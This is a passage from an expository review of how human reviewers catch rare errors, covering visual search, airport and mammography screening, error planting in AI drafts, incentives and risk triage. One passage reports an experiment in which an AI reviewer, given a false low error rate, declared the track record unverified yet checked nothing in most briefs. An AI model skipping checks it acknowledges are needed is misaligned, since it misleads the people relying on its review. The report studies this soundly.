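The remedy that worked was a series of short bursts of frequent targets. Volunteers first trained on 300 X-rayed bags, half of which contained a target. They then screened 1,000 bags at 2% prevalence without feedback. Among these, the experimenters inserted ten bursts of 40 bags at 50% prevalence, telling the volunteers after each bag whether they had been right. The miss rate at 2% prevalence ended up no higher than in the bursts. Feedback probably helped because volunteers received it only when targets were common, which taught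 them to expect targets.

The bursts added 400 bags to every 1,000 real ones. They also raised the false alarm rate and barely changed d′, so the volunteers had mostly become more willing to flag. Reviewers A and B, who have nearly the same d′, illustrate the trade-off. In 1,000 drafts with 20 errors, moving from B's criterion to A's would cut the misses from six to two and raise the false alarms from about 20 to 98, or roughly 20 extra false alarms for each extra error caught. That is worthwhile if a flag takes a minute to check and a miss harms a patient, but not if every flag halts a production system.

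Professionals may benefit more from bursts. Chen and Howe report that both d′ and the readiness to flag rose when researchers tried bursts with cytologists and with the newly trained airport screeners whose improvement Hopkin described. They attribute the difference to the images, since rarity lowers d′ for some kinds of image but not others. But the benefit wears off within a few dozen trials, so an organisation would have to keep repeating the bursts.

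### Reward and exaggerated feedback

Rewarding people for finding rare targets has had mixed results. Navalpakkam and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalised misses, and detection of rare targets recovered. Two other groups reported contradictory findings. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023), people looked for three possible targets under a time limit and earned points that counted towards a lottery. When the rarest target earned the most points, people found it faster and missed it less often than when all three earned the same. However, a target's frequency had a stronger influence than its point value. An employer who copied this scheme would have to know in advance which errors were rare and important, and could pay only for the ones that somebody could confirm.

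Exaggerating how many targets people miss takes no extra resources and strongly shifts their criterion for reporting one. Schwark and colleagues falsely told one group that they had missed a target on 20% of the displays they had correctly called empty. The group then missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms, but the experiment also awarded points, so the effects of the false feedback and the points are hard to separate.

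Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, removed the points. People without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancerous mass added to them, and could correct a hasty answer on the next image. After each of four blocks, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but raised more false alarms and took longer before declaring an image clear. Their d′ did not change detectably. Another group, who read that they were missing only about 16%, performed like the group without feedback.

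This feedback came only at the end of each block, which complicates the idea that only immediate messages matter. A summary may well shift the criterion if it makes misses sound frequent enough. When Kunar and colleagues told people that both their miss rate and their false alarm rate were worse than average, false alarms still rose and misses no longer fell reliably.

Lying to staff about their performance has obvious drawbacks, and the criticised participants also reported the lowest motivation. An honest appeal did better in the same series of experiments. Participants who first read a passage about the medical importance of the search missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral passage, with no detectable rise in false alarms. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters but not people searching for cancers, perhaps because the cancer search already felt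 important. Each group had only 20 people, so these results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

### Planted threats at airports

Airport security routinely uses planted targets, and many countries require them. The system, called threat image projection, inserts a picture of a gun, an explosive or another threat into the X-ray image of a real traveller's bag. A screener who flags the threat immediately gets a message that it was a projected image. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below a set standard has to take remedial training.

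Airports introduced the system mainly to train and monitor screeners, but it may also improve detection directly. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted it relative to those that didn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. This is encouraging, but the airports that adopted the system may have differed from the others in other ways. Performance data from the system are classified, so outside researchers have little chance to check whether the benefit is real, or which images and what frequency produce it.

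Becker and colleagues therefore tested planted targets in the laboratory. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. The researchers scattered 50 extra displays among these, each containing a T, and after each extra display a red circle showed where the T had been. People found more of the ordinary Ts with the planted ones than without them, and scattering the extra displays worked about as well as showing them in a single burst. The proportion of planted targets was high, at two for every real one.

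Their second experiment is more worrying for anyone who plans to plant errors. Participants now looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the planted targets were each letter. The gains below are in standard deviations of participants' individual gains.

| Share of planted targets that were this letter | Gain in detecting the letter |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (not significant) |
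| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Planting targets did not help people find a letter that the researchers never planted. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggests this is because planted targets changed where people looked more than how thoroughly they searched. People inspected about as many of the 24 letters before answering "absent" with planted targets as without them (16.8 against 16.5), but they looked first at letters that resembled the most frequently planted target. In the other three experiments, people took longer to answer "absent" when targets were planted, so persistence may also contribute.

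A fourth experiment compared planted targets with and without feedback. Planted targets raised detection either way, from 69% to 74% on average, so their presence alone seems to make people expect more targets. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because a person who overlooks a planted target otherwise learns nothing from it. They also report that with feedback, detection improved even for the rarely planted letter. However, that result is significant only in a one-sided test, and the direct comparison between the two groups showed no difference.

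### Catch trials against a second reader

The letter experiments produced almost no false alarms, so they could not show whether planted targets cause more of them when a target is hard to recognise. Chen and Howe tested this with a simulation of breast screening, where planted targets are called catch trials. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles any disagreement. Chen and Howe asked whether a single reader with catch trials could do better for the same amount of work. Using one reader per image halves the number of real images each person must view, and Chen and Howe filled the time saved with extra images that always contained a target. The prevalence of targets rose from 4% to 44%. The readers knew about the extra images and their purpose, because a clinic could hardly deceive its radiologists.

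Each version of the experiment had only 14 readers, and most participants were students. In the first, which used letters on a noisy background, catch trials probably raised the hit rate, and there was weaker evidence that they improved d′. The second used fuzzy discs that looked more like tumours and blended into the background. The hit rate probably rose again, but false alarms nearly tripled to about 20%, and there was no sign that d′ had improved over double screening. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

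They add that radiologists would probably do no better, since the students' false alarm rates were no higher than those of radiologists reading real mammograms. This argument is weak because a false alarm rate depends on the reader's criterion for flagging as well as on skill. A poor reader who rarely flags anything can have the same rate as a good reader who flags readily. Also, the comparison was with two readers and an arbiter, not with an unaided single reader, so a tie in sensitivity does not mean that the catch trials had no effect.

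Together, the experiments suggest that planting targets does little harm when a target is unmistakable once found, but considerable harm when it remains ambiguous. AI errors include both kinds. A reviewer can settle doubts about a revenue figure by looking it up, so being more suspicious of figures would lead to some extra lookups but few wrong rejections. There is nothing to look up when judging whether a summary is fair, so planting unfair summaries might mostly lead reviewers to complain about fair ones.

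### Planting errors in AI output

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose planting errors to measure reviewers' performance when natural errors are too rare. Software testers already plant faults in code, and nuclear reactor operators requalify on simulated emergencies. To apply the method to AI drafts, an organisation would have independent experts verify a set of drafts, then introduce one known error into some of them, such as replacing a revenue figure with the previous quarter's or deleting an allergy warning. It would leave the other drafts unchanged to measure false alarms.

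A projected gun is harmless if the screener misses it, but a planted overdose could reach a patient. The software would therefore have to intercept every planted error that a reviewer approves, and it could show the correction at that moment. Because these corrections would appear only for drafts with errors, they should not teach the reviewer to expect sound drafts, as feedback on the whole queue might.

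The number of planted errors needed depends on the precision wanted. If a reviewer misses a share m of n planted errors, the 95% margin of error is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n)

Take a reviewer who really misses 30% of errors and checks 100 drafts a day, with one draft in 50 containing a planted error.

| Planted errors | Margin of error | Drafts reviewed | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
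| 20 | ±20 points | 1,000 | 10 |
| 81 | ±10 points | 4,050 | about 41 |
| 323 | ±5 points | 16,150 | about 162 |

After two weeks, the estimate of a reviewer's miss rate could be anywhere between 10% and 50%, which is nearly useless for judging one person. An organisation could estimate a team's average much sooner by pooling its reviewers' results. Even a reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10%.

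Measuring d′ requires sound drafts as well as flawed ones. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 flawed and 100 sound cases give d′ a standard error of about 0.25 for a reviewer who catches half of the errors and flags 5% of the sound cases. Two such reviewers would need to differ by about 0.7 for the difference to be statistically reliable. Using four times as many sound cases lowers the standard error to 0.16. Adding sound cases helps this much because false alarms are rare, so a few more or fewer change d′ considerably.

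A separate test session in which half the drafts are flawed would be much quicker and may be good enough for ranking reviewers. When Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a letter search at both 50% and 10% prevalence, scores at the two levels correlated at 0.67. But the average score (hits minus false alarms) was 0.56 at 50% prevalence and 0.40 at 10%. An organisation that took its miss rate from such a session would probably underestimate how often reviewers miss errors in its ordinary queue.

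Planting errors in the ordinary queue creates a milder form of the same problem, because reviewers encounter errors more often. The measured miss rate applies to a queue with planted errors, and reviewers may miss a larger share of errors if the planting stops after the test.

The results can also be used to estimate roughly how many real errors escaped review. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and 14 real ones, there were probably about 20 real errors, and six of them escaped. This assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. An invented procedure that an editor pastes into an AI draft may stand out, in which case more than six real errors have escaped.

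Published trials of planted errors in a working AI review queue are hard to find. Biro's simulation planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages to measure how many of them physicians would catch, but it didn't test whether planting errors made the physicians more alert. Litvak planted 100 errors to test AI reviewers, not people. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that companies periodically plant errors in AI output, track whether reviewers detect them and share the results anonymously with the team. The advice is sensible but is based on experience in other fields.

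The main objection to the method is that planted errors measure only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. Gan and Gan accept this, and say that the planted errors should belong to the classes the organisation has committed to catching. Becker's second experiment strengthens the objection, because people got no better at finding targets the researchers had never planted, and looked first at things that resembled the planted ones. A team that plants only wrong figures may train its reviewers to read the numbers first, and a falling miss rate would then be no evidence that they catch omissions. Omissions are easy to plant by deleting a line from a sound draft, but errors of a kind nobody has noticed are hard to plant. Coney also recommends auditing approved output for errors that reviewers missed, and those audits could supply new kinds of error to plant.

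## What happens to review as AI error rates fall

When an AI system makes fewer errors, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of the ones that remain, which would offset part of the improvement. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- As AI systems improve, a smaller share of their output contains errors.
- Reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer.
- Escaped errors, those still in the output after review, therefore fall more slowly than AI errors.

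The number of errors that escape review is the number of items times the error rate times the miss rate. If the number of items stays the same while the error rate falls tenfold and the miss rate doubles, escaped errors fall only fivefold. They would rise only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than the error rate shrank.

As AI improves, it makes fewer errors on the same task. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI model that drafted the financial briefs made no errors of its own in 140 attempts, so the experimenter had to plant every wrong figure. But organisations can respond to better AI by giving it harder work. In an experiment described in the same paper, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% got the task right, compared with 60 to 71% of those who used AI. If an organisation keeps moving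 AI on to tasks like this, the error rate in its review queue may not fall.

The evidence that people miss more errors when errors are rare comes mostly from visual search, and little of it concerns rates below 1%. The miss rate could also rise because the remaining errors are subtler. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts caught 55% of the ratings that were wrong by four points but only 29% of those wrong by two. If AI systems stop making large errors first, reviewers will miss a larger share of the remaining errors even if rarity itself has no effect.

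### A worked example

Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2, for whom missing an error costs 50 times as much as flagging a sound draft. This reviewer keeps the total cost lowest by flagging every draft that has more than a 1 in 51 chance of containing an error. The criterion that achieves this is

c = ln[((1 − p)/p)/50]/d′

where p is the AI system's error rate and ln is the natural logarithm. At an error rate of 20% there are four sound drafts for each flawed one, so c is ln(4/50)/2, or −1.26. The reviewer flags drafts very readily. As errors become rarer, the same rule makes the reviewer stricter about what to flag.

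| AI error rate | Criterion (c) | Miss rate | Sound drafts flagged | Errors per 10,000 drafts | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.26 | 1% | 60% | 2,000 | 24 |
| 2% | −0.01 | 16% | 16% | 200 | 31 |
| 0.2% | 1.15 | 56% | 1.6% | 20 | 11 |

The AI system makes a hundred times fewer errors, but the number the reviewer misses only halves. That number first rises, peaking at about 35 when the error rate is near 5%. A reviewer who kept the original criterion throughout would miss only about 0.2 errors at the lowest error rate, but would still flag about 60% of the sound drafts.

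This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and it assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and the costs, that every flagged error gets fixed, and that d′ stays at 2 however good the AI system becomes. A d′ of 2 may be generous. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and flagged 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. At that value, the escaped errors in the three rows become 4, 57 and 19, so the better AI system ends up with more than four times as many. But the first figure is misleadingly low, because the reviewer flags 96% of the sound drafts and so has nearly everything redone.

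People may also shift their criterion less than the ideal amount given by the formula. Fleck and Mitroff's participants set theirs about 0.8 higher when 2% of displays contained targets than when 50% did, fairly close to the ideal shift of 1.05. The radiologists tested by Evans and colleagues set theirs only 0.44 higher in the clinic than in the laboratory, compared with almost 3 under the formula, though the stakes in the two settings also differed. If the reviewer in the example shifted only half the ideal amount, they would miss about three errors at the lowest AI error rate instead of 11. Missed errors would still fall more slowly than AI errors, but the reduction would be worthwhile.

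### A bias or a sensible response to the odds

The reviewer who misses 56% of errors is doing nothing wrong by the standard of the example. Returning to the original criterion would catch about 11 more errors but raise nearly 5,900 more false alarms, or about 535 for each extra error caught. That would be worthwhile if a miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it were only 50 times as bad. At a ratio of 1,000 to 1 and the lowest error rate, the ideal reviewer misses only 9% of errors and flags 26% of the sound drafts. The same reviewing behaviour can therefore be sensible when checking for typing errors but reckless when checking drug doses.

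Reviewers also have a personal reason to avoid false alarms, which bring them extra work or an argument with a colleague, while the harm from a miss usually falls on a patient or customer. Suppose that, for the reviewer, a miss is only ten times as bad as a false alarm. By the formula, they would then miss 83% of errors at the lowest error rate. This reviewer is responding sensibly to the odds and their own interests, but an employer who puts the ratio at 50 to 1 would rightly consider the criterion too high. Warning such a reviewer about bias would probably achieve less than reducing the work and conflict that false alarms cause them.

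### Complacency with reliable machines

In the worked example, the reviewer examines every draft equally closely. People who monitor reliable machines often look less closely, which researchers call complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, complacency is generally defined as monitoring a system less than one should and performing worse as a result. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement. A complacent operator relies on the machine because they overestimate its competence.

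In a classic 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers in a simple flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. They also had to notice when the system missed one. They detected far fewer of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very well whether or not its reliability varied. This suggests that people miss failures when automation is steady and they have other work to do, a more specific finding than the common summary that reliable automation makes people careless. Many people who review AI output are in this situation, since they have other duties and the system may perform at the same level for months.

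Other work does link complacency to how reliable the automation is. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though even then they did worse than people working without it. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes a more recent experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with AI assistance. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those whose AI was right only 75% of the time stayed more alert and critical.

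Using a worse AI system would still be an odd remedy, because reviewers would have more errors to catch. Bad advice can also harm people's decisions. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people classified shapes more efficiently when an automated aid gave them valid cues than when it gave them invalid ones.

### When checking stops paying

Looking less closely can itself be sensible when time is costly. *Counting the Bandages* models a worker who searches an AI draft for an error. If there is one, finding it takes κ minutes on average and repairing it takes R minutes. If the worker misses it, someone later loses C minutes. Checking pays only when the AI system's error rate is above

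q† = κ/(C − R)

If an error takes five minutes to find and ten to repair, and an escaped error loses 600 minutes, the break-even error rate is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the worker should keep checking until the chance that the draft contains an undetected error has fallen to 0.85%, because another minute of checking would then save less than a minute. Below that rate, the worker should not check at all.

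| AI error rate | Checking time per draft | Miss rate | Escaped errors per 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 4% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 85 |
| 0.2% | none | 100% | 20 |

Cutting the error rate from 20% to 2% saves the worker 11.5 minutes a draft, but the same number of errors reaches the reader. Quality improves only after the AI system becomes good enough for the worker to stop checking. It is reassuring that this result resembles the earlier example's, since this model has no false alarms and no criterion. However, the plateau in escaped errors is exact only if each further minute of looking has the same chance of revealing a remaining error. With other search curves, the number of escaped errors drifts as the AI system improves.

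The paper tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, with the time needed for checks and the penalty for missed errors written into its instructions. Looking up all nine figures in a brief took 27 minutes and a missed error carried a penalty of 600 minutes, so a full check was worthwhile whenever the error rate was above 4.5%. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked either none or all of the figures in nearly every review. At an error rate of 2%, it checked none in three quarters of reviews, and from 10% upwards it always checked them all. The paper's model had predicted that checking would increase gradually with the error rate.

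In another condition, the instructions gave an error rate of 3% when the true rate was 30%. The AI reviewer then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and a wrong figure survived in 9 of the 40. No errors survived when the instructions gave the true rate. A warning to treat the stated track record as unverified hardly helped, because in 26 of 40 reviews the AI reviewer called the track record unverified and then checked nothing. These results show that a reviewer who acts consistently on a wrong estimate of the error rate can miss errors they would catch if they knew the true rate. The AI reviewer was largely doing the calculations it had been given, so the results don't show how people would behave.

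Someone who has stopped checking is also unlikely to discover that the estimate is wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. *Counting the Bandages* calculates that an organisation would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%.

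### Paying people to stay alert

An employer can try to pay reviewers to check more than they would choose to. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose that checking a draft properly always reveals any error and takes effort that the reviewer values at $1. The employer cannot observe the effort, so it pays a bonus for every finished draft that proves correct. If the AI system gets one draft in five wrong, checking earns the reviewer an extra bonus on one draft in five, so the bonus must be at least $5 to make checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 2% it must be at least $50, and at 0.2% at least $500. The reviewer also collects the bonus for drafts that were correct from the start, so at the 0.2% error rate the employer pays at least $500 a draft for $1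 worth of effort.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. When pay rises linearly with accuracy, the payment needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes that depend only on accuracy, such as a large prize for a perfect record, cannot avoid the problem. Under these schemes, the minimum payment for a reviewer indifferent to risk grows with the logarithm of 1/p, which is much slower but still without limit.

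According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational manager might respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, by relying on AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Yin and colleagues probably overstate the problem for professionals, because they assume that pay can never be negative. A $500 fine for each escaped error would give the reviewer in the example the same reason to check, and a reviewer who checked every draft properly would never pay it. Physicians and auditors already face similar penalties through lawsuits and the loss of a licence. But fines work only if escaped errors are discovered, and they would also encourage reviewers to flag too much, an effect the model leaves out.

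Yin and colleagues propose instead paying reviewers for catching planted errors. If one draft in 50 contains a planted error and the reviewer earns $50 for each one they catch, checking is worth an average of $1 a draft, however rarely the AI system errs. The planted errors must look like real ones, because reviewers who could recognise them would collect the money and skip the rest of the work.

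### Sorting the queue by risk

The main design response is to have people review only the part of the queue where errors are most likely. Reviewers then see errors more often and spend their time on the drafts that need review.

In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026), AI models translated passages from Pali, the language of an early Buddhist canon. A panel of stronger models then scored each translation for risk without seeing a human translation. In a set of 3,000 translations, the 10% with the highest risk scores contained 81.6% of the major errors, so major errors were about 40 times as common in that group as in the rest.

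At the worked example's lowest error rate, this split would put about 16 of the 20 errors into a queue of 1,000 drafts, raising the error rate there from 0.2% to 1.6%. The ideal reviewer would miss about three of those 16. Nobody would read the other 9,000 drafts, which contain just under four errors. The reviewer would do a tenth of the reading, and about seven errors would escape in total, compared with 11 when the reviewer reads everything. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it keeps d′ at 2, even though the sound drafts in a sorted queue are the suspicious-looking ones and should be harder to tell from flawed drafts.

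The translation result also has weaknesses as a guide to other work. AI models labelled the 3,000 translations, although Metzger checked the approach against 500 judged by a human. The sorting was clearly worse when the scoring models were no stronger than the translators, so an organisation that already uses the best available model for its drafts has no stronger one to sort them.

Breast screening provides better evidence, because biopsies and cancer registries can show whether many of the readings were correct. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, an AI system scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Two radiologists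 read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the others.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes a German programme in which AI tagged the least suspicious examinations as normal, but two radiologists still read them. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which radiologists did not read low-risk examinations.

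| | Sweden | Germany | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who read the low-risk examinations | One radiologist | Two radiologists | Nobody |
| Change in reading workload | −44.2% | Not directly assessed | −63.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, standard reading | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| Change in women recalled for tests | +8% (not significant) | −2.5% (not significant) | +14.8% |

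Detection rose in all three countries. The Swedish result is the most convincing because the researchers randomly assigned women to AI-supported screening or standard reading and also counted the cancers that screening missed. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report that AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

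None of the studies shows how much of the gain came from sorting, because the AI systems also pointed radiologists to suspicious areas in the images. The size of the gain is also uncertain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* combined MASAI with two other prospective trials and found an average increase in detection of 13%, but advises against using that figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

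Recalls in Spain rose too much to pass the study's test for being no worse than standard reading, according to the abstract on cancer.fr (2026). A higher share of cancers in the queue could have made radiologists more willing to flag cases, but the marks on the images could also have caused the rise.

### Errors in the part nobody reads

The German data give some idea of how many cancers would be missed if radiologists skipped the examinations that AI tagged as normal. AI tagged 262,055 examinations, and radiologists found 45 cancers among them, or 0.17 per 1,000, compared with 14 per 1,000 among the other examinations. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the AI group would still have had a detection rate 16.7% higher than standard reading, because the gains elsewhere would have outweighed the missed cancers. Reading the tagged examinations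 also led to more than 3,000 recalls of women who turned out not to have cancer.

The 45 cancers are a minimum because they include only those a radiologist noticed. In the AI group, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag. They found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. When neither radiologist used the AI software for their report, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. Complacency would produce this difference, but the numbers are small, the radiologists chose which software to use, and some in the comparison group could have seen the tag in their worklist. If the tag makes radiologists less careful, reading low-risk examinations quickly gives less protection than you would expect from the number of readers.

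The errors in the unread part are also likely to resemble one another, since they are the ones the sorting system missed. Better sorting doesn't necessarily fix this. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in the main US food-assistance programme. When AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only the flagged cases, and 25 did if ordinary review continued alongside. When it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. Ordinary review still helped because there were some kinds of error the AI system could not detect.

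A sorting system can also become less accurate when the material it sorts changes. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when hospitals ran Google's breast-screening AI on live cases at 12 sites, the images differed enough from the earlier data that the researchers had to reset its threshold. Without such a correction, more cancers could end up among the cases that no reviewer reads.

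Auditing a random sample of the unread part would reveal a large failure but not a small one. At the rate in the German data, a sample of 1,000 tagged examinations would have an 84% chance of containing none of the 45 cancers. Auditors would also be likely to miss the most when targets are this rare. An organisation could reduce these misses by mixing the sample, unmarked, into the high-risk queue, where reviewers expect to find errors, but errors would then make up a smaller share of that queue.

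Gaube and colleagues distinguish correcting single outputs from what they call systemic oversight, in which people monitor results over many cases and then retrain or redesign the system. Apart from audits, only systemic oversight can find errors in the unread part, and it depends on those errors becoming visible later. Breast screening suits this unusually well because doctors often diagnose a missed cancer before the next screening round, and a registry records it. AI-written text rarely has comparable follow-up.

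## Pacing: time per item, length of session and approval prompts

Pacing covers how long the reviewer has for each item, who controls that time, how long the session lasts, and whether items come in batches or interrupt other work. These can vary separately. A radiologist can take as long as necessary over each mammogram and still work for two hours without a break. A programmer whose AI agent asks permission to run a command may decide in a second, halfway through another task.

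| Task | Who controls the time per item | Time per item | How items arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock test (1948) | The experimenter | A moment | One continuous watch of two hours |
| Airport baggage screening | The screener, up to a limit and with passengers waiting | About 4 seconds | A stream, for up to 20 minutes under EU rules |
| Breast screening in England | The reader | 36 seconds (median) | Batches of about 35 |
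| Code review | The reviewer | No fixed limit | Requests, whenever colleagues finish something |
| An AI agent's approval prompts | The user | No fixed limit | Interruptions to other work |

### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more jumps after about half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports that it still influences working rules. Some rules for cervical screening call for a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

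The vigilance decrement grows with time on watch, whereas the prevalence effect appears even when people can search each picture for as long as they want. The two are easy to confuse because someone who has watched for an hour and found nothing is both more tired and more convinced there is nothing to find. Either can also make people flag fewer items of every kind.

In *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional baggage screeners work through simulated X-ray images for 60 minutes, varying both the breaks and the share of bags containing a threat. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. The share of bags containing a threat shifted the screeners' criterion, meaning how readily they judged that a bag contained one, but the study found no fall in performance over the hour in either group. Those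 who worked without breaks reported more distress.

Little of the evidence on the vigilance decrement comes from real work. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 publications on it in the Medline database, but only four earlier studies that had looked for it in people doing their actual jobs.

### Airport screeners

One of those four took place at an international airport. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) compared 22 screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes at a time with 19 who kept to the usual 20 minutes, over four months. About 2% of the images contained planted threats, and both groups found about 86% of those threats.

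Detection stayed steady through a session when screeners handled images at a low or average rate, but fell over time when the rate was high. An earlier study by Meuter and Lacherez, also based on planted threats at an airport, found the same pattern. Detection fell only when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. It dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the miss rate roughly doubled.

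Long sessions therefore seem to do the most harm when the work is also fast. But both studies measured work rate by how many images each screener got through, so a screener who chose to hurry was counted as having a heavy load. Some of the extra misses may come from hurrying rather than from the number of bags waiting.

The airport study also provides little evidence about a compulsory hour of screening, because screeners could stop when they felt tired and their average session lasted 35 minutes. Buser and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes, and their evidence doesn't support going much beyond that suggestion. They also found that differences between individual screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in detection as time, load and the other measured conditions combined. An employer might gain more from choosing and training screeners well than from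 adjusting shift length.

### A trial with 1.2 million women

In England, two readers examine every screening mammogram, usually working through a batch in the same order. If readers become less alert during a batch, both will be least alert when reading the same women's mammograms. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy by having the two readers work through the batch in opposite directions.

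The trial included 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches to the same order or the opposite order, and 360 readers examined them.

| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the trial was large enough for the result to be informative. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, which excludes an increase of that size.

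The remedy could work only if readers got worse during a batch, and they apparently did not. The odds that an individual reader would detect a cancer were almost the same for the 40th case as for the first. One weakness of the trial is that readers did not follow the intended order for about 13% of the women in the opposite-order group. Another is that the second reader could see the first reader's decision at most centres, though the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid that decision.

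A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, so readers' accuracy might decline over longer sessions. The 2024 analysis used the trial's records to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which takes even fast readers over an hour. It also counted cancers diagnosed within three years of an all-clear result, so it could measure misses as well as detections.

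### Faster reading and fewer recalls

Readers changed considerably over these long sessions, but mostly in how readily they recalled women for further tests.

| Cases since the last break | Average time per case | Women the reader would recall |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 73.7 seconds | 4.66% |
| 100th case | 60.6 seconds | 3.69% |
| 200th case | 55.1 seconds | 3.24% |

By the 200th case, readers were spending a quarter less time on each woman and recalling 30% fewer women, but the share of cancers they found did not fall significantly. Their criterion rose, meaning they needed stronger evidence to recall a woman, while d′, which measures how well they could tell women with cancer from those without, did not clearly change. Readers who went through the batch backwards showed the same pattern, so it did not arise simply because the women at the start were harder to assess.

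Taylor-Phillips and colleagues explain this with the two thresholds from research on rare targets. As a session goes on, readers stop searching sooner and want more evidence before recalling anyone. They may miss few additional cancers as a result, because experts learn a lot from their first glance at a mammogram and look at the most important areas early. The last few seconds of searching might then lead to more false alarms than detected cancers.

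The analysis does not rule out a modest drop in cancer detection, however. The estimated odds of detection changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases, with a confidence interval of 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 8%, with an interval from a fall of about 21% to a rise of 3%.

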